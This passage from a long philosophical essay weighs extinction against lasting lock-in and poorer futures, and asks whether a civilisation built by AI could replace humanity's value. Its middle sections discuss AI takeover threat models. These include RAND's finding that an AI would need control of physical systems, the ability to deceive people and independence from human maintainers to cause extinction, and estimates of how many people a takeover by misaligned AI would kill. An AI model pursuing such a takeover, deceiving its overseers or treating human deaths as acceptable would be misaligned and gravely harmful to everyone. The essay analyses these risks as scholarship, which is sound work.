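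Lock-in could start well before any of these technologies exist. A government that is secure for 10 years might use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A coup in the next few years could therefore have permanent effects if the new rulers still hold power when AGI arrives.

Some critics doubt that anything would last so long. Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that even a power that ruled the Earth for a very long time would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That limit is still a thousand times longer than the million years assumed in the smallest population estimate given earlier. A reader of the LessWrong post *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objects that signals travel too slowly between stars to keep a single culture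 uniform. This seems a good objection to one galactic culture but a weaker one to lasting ownership, because distant settlements could diverge culturally and still differ according to who founded them.

In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi say, without calculating it, that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill's essay cites 2025 forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, that gave AGI a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2100. Those forecasts cover only when AGI will arrive. His evidence that rulers would use it for lock-in comes from history, including Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It's easy to believe that a ruler like Innocent would use AGI for lock-in if he had it, but much harder to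 say whether he would succeed.

If lock-in is possible, permanence doesn't distinguish extinction from every other outcome. A high risk of extinction in every century, as in Thorstad's model, wouldn't change this comparison, because it would shorten the expected life of a locked-in society just as it would shorten the future gained by preventing an extinction.

### If everything except extinction fades

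Someone who finds all this too speculative may go back to the view that only extinction has lasting effects, which MacAskill and Assadi call persistence scepticism. That view seems to justify focusing on extinction even if Dichotomy is false.

But the sceptic's view doesn't justify Maxipok. If the differences between civilisations fade, what matters is that some civilisation exists, so the sceptic should maximise the chance that a civilisation of human origin survives. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build a civilisation, which would also be of human origin. The sceptic therefore has no long-run reason to prevent an AI takeover, although the deaths would still be terrible.

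The reply that a civilisation run by AI would be worse than ours may be true, but it assumes that the difference in quality would last. Anyone who accepts that assumption about AI needs a reason to deny it about, for example, a world dominated by the United States and one dominated by China. MacAskill grants that two human futures may resemble each other more than either resembles an AI's, but he thinks they could still differ dramatically in value.

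The same reasoning makes even human extinction less special. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the chance that someone would replace us is 75%. Preventing human extinction would then make the difference between some civilisation and none only 25% of the time. If the replacements would be about as good as us, the long-run value of preventing extinction falls by 75%. These figures are guesses, but a sceptic who ignores them is assuming that nobody would replace us.

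This view therefore supports the first person in the exchange less than it seems to. On this view, extinction is special because all civilisations are equally good in the long run, but the fear of AI depends on some being better than others.

### Surviving and flourishing

In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls P "Surviving" and K "Flourishing", and compares how much we would gain by raising each to 100%. He starts from the figures used earlier, a P of 80% and a K of 10%, which he says are close to his own views.

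Completely solving the problem of survival would raise P from 80% to 100%, a gain of 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible future. Completely solving the problem of flourishing would raise K from 10% to 100%, a gain of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising K from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

The next table gives the same comparison for other starting points. The top row comes from Forethought's supplement to the essay.

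| Chance of survival (P) | Value of the surviving future (K) | Gain from certain survival | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

Let P be the chance that we survive this century, and K the expected value of the future if we do, as a share of the best feasible future. Flourishing offers a larger gain than survival whenever K is lower than P. Replying to critics on LessWrong, under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill says that if K is 10%, his argument works as long as the risk of catastrophe this century is below 90%. But he accepts that it gets much weaker as the risk rises. The gain from flourishing is 36 times the gain from survival at a 20% risk, but only 2.25 times at an 80% risk.

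K matters just as much, and its value depends heavily on what counts as the best feasible future. Forethought sets the top of the scale at the 99.99th percentile, meaning a future so good that we should expect only one in ten thousand to be better. The happy world of a hundred billion people might score close to zero. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays in the series with MacAskill, warns in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* against thinking of such a world as barren, since its joy and freedom would be real.

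People who think that happy world is nearly as good as a future can get should give K a much higher value. If K is 90% and P is 80%, certain survival would gain 18% and full flourishing only 8%. The factor of 36 therefore depends on the claim that even a wonderful future would probably miss most of what is possible. That claim is at least as controversial as any estimate of the risk from AI.

### Whether anyone can improve the surviving future

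The ratios compare two complete solutions, neither of which exists. MacAskill calls tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would produce, the strongest argument against his view. Because of this objection, he says only that work on flourishing is about as important as work on survival.

Forethought's supplement gives several reasons for doubt. A single laboratory can work on making AI safe and a single charity can stockpile protective equipment, but many governments would need to agree on rules about who owns space or what rights AI systems have. Most people want to stay alive, so evidence of danger can persuade them to act. Few care as much about the moral mistakes of a distant century, and some would oppose rights for AI systems out of self-interest. If AGI is less than three years away, a new field of research may come too late to help.

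On the other side, Forethought points out that work to prevent an AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago, and that dozens of organisations now do it. That shows a field can grow, but not that its work has reduced the risk.

Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so these two factors roughly cancel out. It thinks the problem of flourishing is about 100 times larger. Taken literally, these figures would make extra work on flourishing about 100 times as valuable, but Forethought claims only that the two are at least comparable in value. That caution seems wise because Forethought's ranges allow for anything from work on survival being about five times better to work on flourishing being almost 100,000 times better.

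People had already argued about much of this in March 2025, when the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. In its *Discussion Thread*, several participants said improving the future mattered more in principle but doubted anyone could do it. One thought extinction was one of very few things, perhaps the only one, whose effects would last. Another was uneasy about shaping the future beyond ensuring there is one, because ideals that seemed fine a century ago often look bad today. MacAskill shares some of that worry, and would rather aim for a society that can work out for itself what a great future is than commit anyone to a particular ideal.

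Another participant doubted that the work was neglected, since nearly every political movement tries to improve the future. Someone replied that these movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past fifty years, and that few people are planning for a world in which AGI is common. The researcher Peter Wildeford thought the choice was less clear-cut than people supposed, because a lot of work on global catastrophes deals with many dangers short of extinction.

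Space governance shows how hard the practical side is. In the thread with Moorhouse, a reader argued that countries seldom agree on space treaties and that a dominant power could ignore them anyway. Moorhouse agreed that nobody should expect binding treaties to hold. He still thinks space governance is worth researching, partly because AI and automated factories could let people expand into space within decades. He doesn't think it should be the next big cause.

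MacAskill and Assadi suggest other measures, such as major treaties that lapse unless countries renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and rules that stop any one country or company from controlling AGI. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill says the case for his approach "stands or falls" with how compelling such actions are, and that for now they are only possibilities.

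Work on survival has a similar problem. A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that Maxipok assumes we know how to reduce existential risk. Some people want to stop or slow AI development, while others want to press on, hoping to make AI safe before someone less careful builds it. If we can't tell which approach lowers the risk, tractability is a weaker reason to put survival first.

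## Whether an AI that ended humanity would end all value

An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to build anything, but an AI that did so might keep running its factories and data centres and go on to build a civilisation of its own. Under the foreclosure argument, both outcomes count as the loss of everything.

People often use the word "doom" for three outcomes that differ in who is left.

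| Outcome | Is it extinction? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No intelligent life | Yes | Other animals, and whatever later evolves or arrives |
| Humans dead, AI active | Yes | Whatever the AI builds |
| Humans alive but powerless | No | The survivors, and whatever the AI builds |

Writers on AI risk don't always distinguish these outcomes. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify "omnicidal" events, in which all or almost all humans die, so their category includes disasters with survivors. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* treats extinction as one form of permanent disempowerment. Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, goes further, treating total unemployment and extinction as basically one issue because both would follow from AI that does everything better than people. Grouping these outcomes makes sense for someone who cares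 mainly about who controls the future, but it obscures differences in how many people die and what replaces them.

### Whether AI could kill literally everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examines whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction, since a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

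Nuclear war failed this test. The nine nuclear powers have just over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone or to irradiate all usable farmland. Even if an AI exploded them where they would start the largest fires, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease came closer to killing everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes passages from the report in which the team couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out. The team also considered combining methods, such as a pandemic followed by nuclear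 strikes on the surviving population centres.

The clearest threat was heat from greenhouse gases that factories can make, which are far stronger than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic the world produces each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans, whereas people could survive warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. RAND called these gases a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of its hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

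Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last requirement suggests that extinction would leave a world with AI in it. An AI that could hunt down the last survivors of a pandemic, for example, would probably still be running after they died. Greenhouse gases are a possible exception, because they could go on heating the planet after the machines that made them had broken down.

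The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligence needn't limit itself to three methods chosen by people much less capable than it. It also pointed out that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that took control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. This is a good criticism of treating mass killing as the first step, but it doesn't show that an AI in control would go on to cause extinction.

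RAND's finding that extinction is implausible unless someone intends it also depends on which scenarios the team chose. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, the AI scenario most directly linked to extinction is a loss of control in which the system is indifferent to human survival. Such a system might alter the Earth's environment on a huge scale for some other purpose, and kill everyone without intending to.

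### How many people a takeover would kill

Ryan Greenblatt starts from this kind of indifference in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and supposes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people then alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of literal extinction within 300 years. He warns that these are low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

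If the AIs had no reason to spare people, he thinks their industry would kill everyone as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans. But sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually use. Even a very weak reason to spare people might therefore be enough, and he thinks the AIs would probably have one, either because of their training or because someone else, such as aliens, might offer them something in return for keeping humans alive. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of his 25% estimate. Most of the rest comes from AIs that kill people to win or keep power, or that have some specific motive to harm them.

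But one billionth of the reachable galaxies may still be an entire galaxy. An AI that only mildly preferred humanity to survive might prefer to have another hundred billion stars. Greenblatt means a different kind of concern, strong enough that the AI would give up a billionth of its resources no matter how much it had. Many people have that kind of concern, since few would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a galaxy. Nobody knows whether training would produce it in an AI.

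In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either few deaths or almost total extinction. He reasons that if people saw that the oceans were about to boil, they would fight, and either they would win early or the AI would have a reason to exterminate them. He compares this pattern to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, while only a small minority kill about half the passengers.

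His overall estimate, which includes the chance that no takeover happens, is as follows:

| Deaths caused by superintelligence | Probability |
|---|---|
| Less than 1% of people | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% | 8% |
| Everyone, or all but a tiny group kept as if in a zoo | 29% |

Levin expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. The crash statistics illustrate the pattern he has in mind, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is, because there are no past takeovers to count.

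With 8 billion people alive, the gap between 50% and 89% is about 3 billion deaths, which matters enormously on a person-affecting view. On the total view it matters much less, because AIs control the rest of history in both cases. Redwood Research expects the future to be much worse even if humans survive but hold no power. So the long-run value lost depends much more on what the AIs would do with everything else than on whether a few million people live on in shelters.

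### If the AIs matter too

Supporters of delaying AI usually argue, as Bostrom did, that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a long delay. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts this argument when the risk is an asteroid. For AI, he says, it works only if a civilisation of AIs would be worth far less than ours, and people who make the argument rarely defend that assumption. He suspects that many of them simply want the human species to continue, much as a nationalist wants a nation to continue whatever happens to its citizens.

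Barnett calls extinction a devastating tragedy for the people who would die, but not an astronomical loss. If the far future would be about equally good whether or not humanity survives, the case for delay depends mostly on people alive now, as in Bostrom's later calculations. In Barnett's version, a ten-year pause that halves a 2% risk of extinction would save about 80 million people in expectation but lead to around 680 million deaths, all of which he assumes AI-driven medicine would have prevented. That assumption is optimistic, since even a very capable AI would take time to cure ageing and get the treatment to everyone.

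One reply to Barnett is that the AIs might not be conscious. A galaxy full of machines that feel nothing would contain no wellbeing, so on the total view it would be worth nothing. Barnett answers that many people who fear AI also believe consciousness depends on what a system computes, not what it is made of, and on that theory AIs could well be conscious. The largest population estimates given earlier also rely on digital minds, so anyone who uses them has accepted that computers can support conscious lives. They can still doubt that the particular AI that ended humanity would be conscious. It might pursue its goals without feeling anything, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20 degrees, even if it were far more capable.

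Even conscious AIs might fill the universe with things we would find worthless. The standard example is a "paperclipper", an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Barnett objects that people also disagree about what is valuable, so we have to ask whose values an AI would fail to share. He adds that real AIs will learn from human writing and won't have random goals. Since we know so little about an AI civilisation, he would suspend judgement about whether it would be better or worse than ours.

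But suspending judgement doesn't make the human and AI futures equally valuable. If only a few uses of the universe's resources are very good, most sets of goals won't lead to them, and an AI's killing everyone would be some evidence that its goals wouldn't either. Human societies might also miss them, as MacAskill and Assadi fear, but people at least already value friendship, music and relief from pain. It is an open question how far an AI would acquire those values by learning from human writing, and much of the disagreement depends on the answer.

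Others object that killing people is wrong, whoever comes afterwards. A man who murders a family and moves into their house doesn't make up for it by raising equally happy children there. This seems right, and Barnett could accept it. But it is an objection to killing 8 billion people, and it gives no reason to also count the loss of 10¹⁴ future lives, which made extinction seem so much worse than other disasters.

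Barnett imagines two endings to show that most people don't put the species first. In one, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in pain, but a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but the first also gives them a hundred wonderful years and spares them a terrible death. Their choice would show that the survival of the species doesn't outweigh everything else, but it could still matter a great deal to them.

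### Hanson on the values of our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. He makes no assumptions about AI in his argument. People's values depend heavily on their culture. Cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects both to change more than fifty times as fast within the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, and that if change is fast enough, some of us will live to come into conflict with them.

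Hanson concedes that this isn't quite the AI scenario people usually fear, in which a single system suddenly improves itself, takes over and kills everyone. A gradual change gives older people a better chance of keeping their property and retiring in peace. But he doesn't think they can count on that if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years does now. He also wonders why it should matter so much whether descendants come from parents or engineers.

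Some of his own valuations appeared on Econlib (2016), an economics website, in a post by the economist Bryan Caplan about Hanson's book *The Age of Em*. An em is a working copy of a particular person's brain, run on a computer. Hanson rated three futures on a scale where 0 is the worst possible and 10 the best:

| Future | Rating |
|---|---|
| Humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally | 2 |
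| Humans reach the age of ems | 5 |
| Humans reach the age of ems, but biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Zero on this scale is the worst future, which may be far worse than an empty universe, so a score of 4.9 doesn't mean that 98% of the value survives. The differences between scores are more informative, if equal steps on the scale represent equal differences in value. Reaching the age of ems adds three points, and losing all biological humans a year later subtracts 0.1, a thirtieth as much.

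Caplan was appalled. He wasn't worried that robots would wipe out humanity, but he thought that if they did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even infinitely many ems would do nothing to mitigate it. Hanson replied in the comments that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the future as a whole is worth a huge amount. So the two could agree that extinction would be a greater disaster than any in history, but they disagree about whether anything else could make up for it.

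One Econlib reader doubted that humans could stay extinct in a world of ems (emulated human minds), because ems could probably make new humans by assembling a genome and synthetic egg and sperm cells. Extinction would then be less permanent than Greaves and MacAskill assume.

But ems would begin with human memories and values, so we can infer little from Hanson's ratings about how he would rate a world run by an AI that had learned quite different goals.

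### Carlsmith's reply

In an essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's criticism in three steps. First, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and steal, and more likely to create a future worth almost nothing. Second, neither expectation is correct. Third, the greater fear is therefore only prejudice in favour of our own group, which Hanson calls "othering" the AIs.

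Most of the dispute is about the middle step. Hanson defends it by arguing that AIs will resemble us more than people expect, and that future humans will resemble us less. He expects developers to shape AIs to fit into jobs and social roles designed for people, and laws to restrain AIs as they restrain us. Carlsmith objects that an AI could do a human job without having human values, and that laws that protect people may not hold once AIs have most of the military power.

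He takes the other half more seriously. If human values really did drift until our descendants were as alien to us as paperclippers, and the world they made was worthless by our standards, we would have a second worry and a reason to take more care over future human values, but a worthless future created by AI would be no better for it.

Taking care over the values we give AIs doesn't have to mean fixing today's values forever or brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. If you divert the boulder to a different button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed.

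Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. We are, but Carlsmith points out that almost anyone would be glad of whatever process gave them their own values. Even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. He would ask instead whether the Greeks themselves, after careful reflection, would be glad they hadn't forced their values on us. Aristotle defended slavery, but good arguments might have changed his mind. If so, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

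Hanson can't easily accept that answer, since he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed. He believes the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, so their example is a strange reason to be relaxed about our own descendants. Carlsmith's reply seems successful within its limits, though he admits that trying to control what later people value still makes him uncomfortable, and he thinks it should.

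### What a successor does to the size of the loss

All of this fits into the earlier formulas with one more number. Let q be the value of the future after humanity loses control, as a fraction of K, the expected value of the future if we avoid catastrophe. Then:

Loss = K − qK = (1 − q)K

If the AIs' future is worth nothing, q is 0 and we lose all of K. If it is worth 30% as much as ours, we lose 70% of K. The formula also covers the case in which people survive but lose power, because q then includes the value of their lives.

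The earlier choice was between a $1 billion AI project and malaria nets that would save about 250,000 lives. The table shows the project's value in expected lives, first if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, and then in Thorstad's model with a constant 20% risk.

| q | Value if 10¹⁴ lives are still to come | Value if the risk stays at 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 500,000 |
| 0.5 | 500 million | 250,000 |
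| 0.9 | 100 million | 50,000 |
| 0.99 | 10 million | 5,000 |

With 10¹⁴ lives to come, the project is better than the nets unless q is above 0.99975. In that case, Barnett's argument makes a practical difference only if the AIs' future would be almost exactly as good as ours, or better. With a constant high risk, the nets are better if q is above 0.5. For anyone who thinks successors can't make up for killing people, the project is worth at least 80,000 lives, because it saves that many people alive today in expectation.

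q compares whole futures, so it depends on how long they last as well as how good each year is. An AI civilisation that lasted ten times as long as ours and was a fifth as good each year would have a q of 2. The loss would be negative, and the total view would count human extinction as an improvement. Many people would see that as a reason to reject the total view. At the other extreme, if the AIs created more suffering than happiness, q might be −0.5, and the loss would be one and a half times K.

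On Hanson's argument, q can rise without AIs getting any better. Suppose a human future achieves 10% of the best possible value and an AI future achieves 2%. Then q, the ratio of the second to the first, is 0.2, and losing control loses 8% of the best possible value. If drifting values reduce the human future to 4%, q rises to 0.5 and the loss shrinks to 2%. Carlsmith's reply, in these terms, is that we should try to get the human future back up to 10%.

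### Later species and aliens

A successor might also replace us after other kinds of extinction. MacAskill's earlier guesses about whether another species or aliens would do so imply a q of 0.75 for a pandemic that killed only humans. Replacement could take a long time. If it took 100 million years, that would use up a tenth of the billion years the Earth should stay habitable, but a much smaller fraction of the future of a species that later settled space.

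An AI could prevent both kinds of replacement. If it boiled the oceans, no other species would evolve here, and if it settled the stars, it would occupy places that aliens might otherwise have reached. If its own civilisation had a q of only 0.1, the loss from extinction by AI would be 0.9K, compared with 0.25K from extinction by pandemic. An AI that leaves a civilisation behind could therefore do more long-run harm than a disaster that leaves no intelligent life.

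Replacement may be less likely than MacAskill guesses. *When Communication Enables Catastrophe* uses the Cold War's near misses to estimate how long civilisations last when they keep nuclear weapons on high alert. It puts the risk at roughly 0.1% to 1% a year. At those rates, half of them would end within about 70 to 700 years, and few alien civilisations would last long enough to reach us. But the only civilisation in the data is our own, and a nuclear war could end a civilisation without killing the species. If the estimate is right, it lowers q for a pandemic, because we are less likely to have successors, and it also lowers K, because we would face the same danger.

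## Not knowing whether the surviving future is good

The foreclosure argument works only if K, the expected value of the surviving future, is positive. If K is negative, the population estimates given earlier count against survival, because a larger population would mean more net misery.

### Why survival might be good on average

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), defend the usual assumption. They add up the welfare of all sentient beings, so extra happy lives make the world better and extra miserable lives make it worse. The expected value of reducing extinction risk then depends almost entirely on futures in which people or their descendants settle space, because those futures contain almost all the expected beings.

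Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin by imagining today's world copied onto other planets. Most people seem to find their lives worth living. But most farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives worse than nothing. Insects and spiders outnumber people by at least 100 million to one, and many small wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. In the model, total welfare is positive if an animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, but negative if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a honeybee's about a million, so one person counts as much as 86,000 bees on the first scale and about 290 on the second. We have no good way to choose between these scales, so we can't tell from copies of today's world whether K is positive or negative.

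Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue mainly from what future people will want. These people might want what we would want after long and well-informed reflection, the exact opposite, or things that seem neutral to us. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the exact opposite is by far the least likely, because many people want others to be happy and few want suffering for its own sake. So when powerful beings deliberately affect the welfare of others, they are likely to improve it more often than not.

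That is a good argument about intended effects, but much of the worst harm is a side effect. Factory farmers cause suffering in order to produce cheap meat. A future civilisation might similarly create huge numbers of digital minds to do its work without considering how they feel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern for others could create enough happiness to outweigh such suffering, because the happiness of a mind designed to be happy could far exceed the suffering of a mind designed for work.

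Suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its resources on minds designed for happiness, which produce 1,000 units of happiness per unit of resources. It spends the rest on working minds, which produce 5 units of suffering per unit of resources. The average per unit of resources is 10 − 4.95, or about +5. If the working minds produce 20 units of suffering instead, the average is 10 − 19.8, or about −10. The reply works with the first set of numbers but not the second, and we have no evidence about which is closer to the truth.

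Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space would be good on most views on which welfare matters, though not on an overwhelming majority of them. They also argue that pessimists have reasons to support human survival, because any aliens or later species that replaced us might care even less about what we value, and because humans might find and relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere.

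Efforts to prevent nuclear war or pandemics also prevent smaller disasters that humanity would survive but that might leave it with worse values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that this adds about half as much long-run value as preventing extinction itself. They don't extend this point to AI, which they think is more likely to kill everyone than to cause a smaller disaster. In a heading, they call the value of preventing extinction "robustly positive" only for causes other than AI. They still think preventing extinction by AI is probably good, because a misaligned AI would probably settle space itself and do worse with it than we would.

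### How much suffering counts

Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on ways to prevent vast suffering in the future, has written a detailed critique of their argument. His main objection is to counting happiness and suffering equally. We can write the issue as:

K = H − wS

Here H is the happiness we expect if humanity survives, S is the suffering, and w is how much a unit of suffering counts compared with a unit of happiness. If the future contains 20 times as much happiness as suffering, K is positive as long as w is below 20. On some views, no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering, so no value of w is high enough to represent these views. K is then negative if we expect survival to lead to more of that suffering than extinction would.

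DiGiovanni's argument for such views starts with a world full of wonderful lives and no suffering. If happiness and suffering simply add up, this world is worse than one where an even larger number of people spend their whole lives in agony, provided the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

But rejecting it can also have implications that are hard to accept. If nothing can make up for extreme suffering, then a paradise for trillions in which one person suffers terribly is worse than an empty universe. DiGiovanni thinks each position has such implications, so people should be much less sure that K is positive. His argument doesn't require certainty that his own view is right.

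Some of his points apply even if suffering has no extra weight. Many people think a very good future needs several things, such as happiness, freedom, friendship and discovery, whereas pain alone is enough to make a future very bad. If a good future needs four things and each has an independent 70% chance, the chance of getting all four is 24%. Futures that just miss being good could still contain a great deal of pain.

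He also worries about futures that are unlikely but huge in scale. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans will spread wild animals across a million Earth-sized planets, or simulate them in similar numbers, that chance adds as much expected wild-animal suffering as there is on Earth. People who rely on a tiny chance of filling the Milky Way with happy lives can't dismiss this possibility just because it's unlikely.

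The possibility that others would replace us doesn't reassure him much either. Suppose human settlement of space would be bad, and there is a 25% chance that someone else would settle our part of it if we died out. Our survival is then better than our extinction only if the others would do more than four times as much harm as we would.

DiGiovanni still argues strongly against causing extinction, partly because altruists should cooperate with people who have other values, and partly because attempts to cause it could lead to other catastrophes. He would rather people worked on making the surviving future less terrible. That seems a sensible response to real doubt about K, and even people confident that K is positive have reason to support much of this work.

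### Pettigrew's argument from risk

Someone can accept that K is positive and still doubt that preventing extinction is the right choice. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, grants that a long happy future is far more likely than a long miserable one, but questions whether we have to maximise expected value.

He describes a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none, which is 50 on average. Under expected value theory she should gamble, but choosing the certain 49 seems perfectly reasonable.

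The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that permits this choice. Let p be the probability of getting at least a certain amount. The theory replaces p with a number that reflects the person's attitude to risk. In Pettigrew's examples this is:

R(p) = pᵏ

If k is 1, the theory gives the same answers as expected value. If k is 1.5, a 50% chance of 100 birds gets a weight of about 0.35, so the gamble is worth only about 35 birds. Pettigrew regards a k of 1.5 as moderate caution.

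He then considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy life. The last column of the table gives the weights when k is 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for the cautious person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
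| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 7 million |

The happy future counts 100 times as much as the miserable one if we weigh them by probability alone, but for the cautious person the miserable one counts almost five times as much. She should therefore prefer to donate to make a peaceful extinction slightly more likely, rather than to make extinction slightly less likely. With these figures, anyone whose k is below about 1.4 should still want to prevent extinction.

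Counting more than pleasure as good doesn't easily reverse this result. Art, science and other achievements might add to the value of the long happy future, but doubling that value isn't enough to reverse the result when k is 1.5, nor is even multiplying it by eight when k is 1.6.

The result depends much more on how unlikely the long happy future is. A k of 1.5 has a moderate effect on a coin toss, but it divides the weight of a 1-in-100,000 chance by more than 300. If the happy future had a 1% chance and the miserable one a 0.01% chance, the ratio of their chances would be the same as before, but the happy future would count almost seven times as much as the miserable one for the cautious person, so she would want to prevent extinction. People who think a long happy future is reasonably likely can therefore accept Pettigrew's theory of risk and reject his conclusion.

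Pettigrew extends the argument to people who don't mind risk. He imagines eight hikers roped together on a dangerous mountain, whose leader must decide, without asking them, whether to go on. Five would take the risk and three would not. He thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that when we choose for others we should give extra weight to the most cautious. Most people dislike risk, and future people probably will too, so perhaps even those who don't mind it should be cautious when choosing for others.

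Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest instead that the hikers' leader should turn back because we shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even if the doctor doesn't know how cautious the patient is.

They add that our choices affect which people will exist, and therefore how cautious those people will be. For example, a child born now might face a gamble between great happiness and misery, and grow up cautious. A different child, born ten years later, might have a safe and satisfactory life but grow up to love risk. If the parents judge their choice by the attitude to risk of the child they have, they will always have chosen wrongly, because the cautious child would have preferred the safe option and the risk-loving child would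 have preferred the gamble.

Their most practical reply is that extinction is a poor way to avoid a miserable future. However cautious we are, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a good or mediocre future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Attempts to hasten extinction would also probably involve war, dangerous technology or environmental damage, any of which could make a long miserable future more likely.

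Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find a strange consequence of Pettigrew's theory. Suppose civilisations on two planets will either both become utopias (70%) or both become dystopias (30%), and the cautious person thinks neither planet is worth the gamble. If humanity survives for a while, there is a 50% chance that it will learn how to reach the other planet and prevent civilisation there. Yet the theory can rank immediate extinction above waiting. If each utopia is worth 100, each dystopia −100 and k is 2, immediate extinction scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Waiting adds a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, and this takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst.

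Pettigrew says he doesn't know what we should conclude, and he hopes the paper won't change where anyone donates. But his argument means that a positive K isn't quite enough to show that we should prevent extinction. We also need a theory of how to act under risk, and many philosophers reject expected value theory for reasons unrelated to extinction.

### Unknown effects that cancel out

So far, everyone has put probabilities on the possible futures. Some philosophers doubt that we have any basis for doing so.

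In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC. The bandit has killed everyone else in a village but spares a pregnant woman on a whim. Two thousand years later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. If we judge the bandit's act by all its consequences, sparing her may have been terrible, and he could not have known that.

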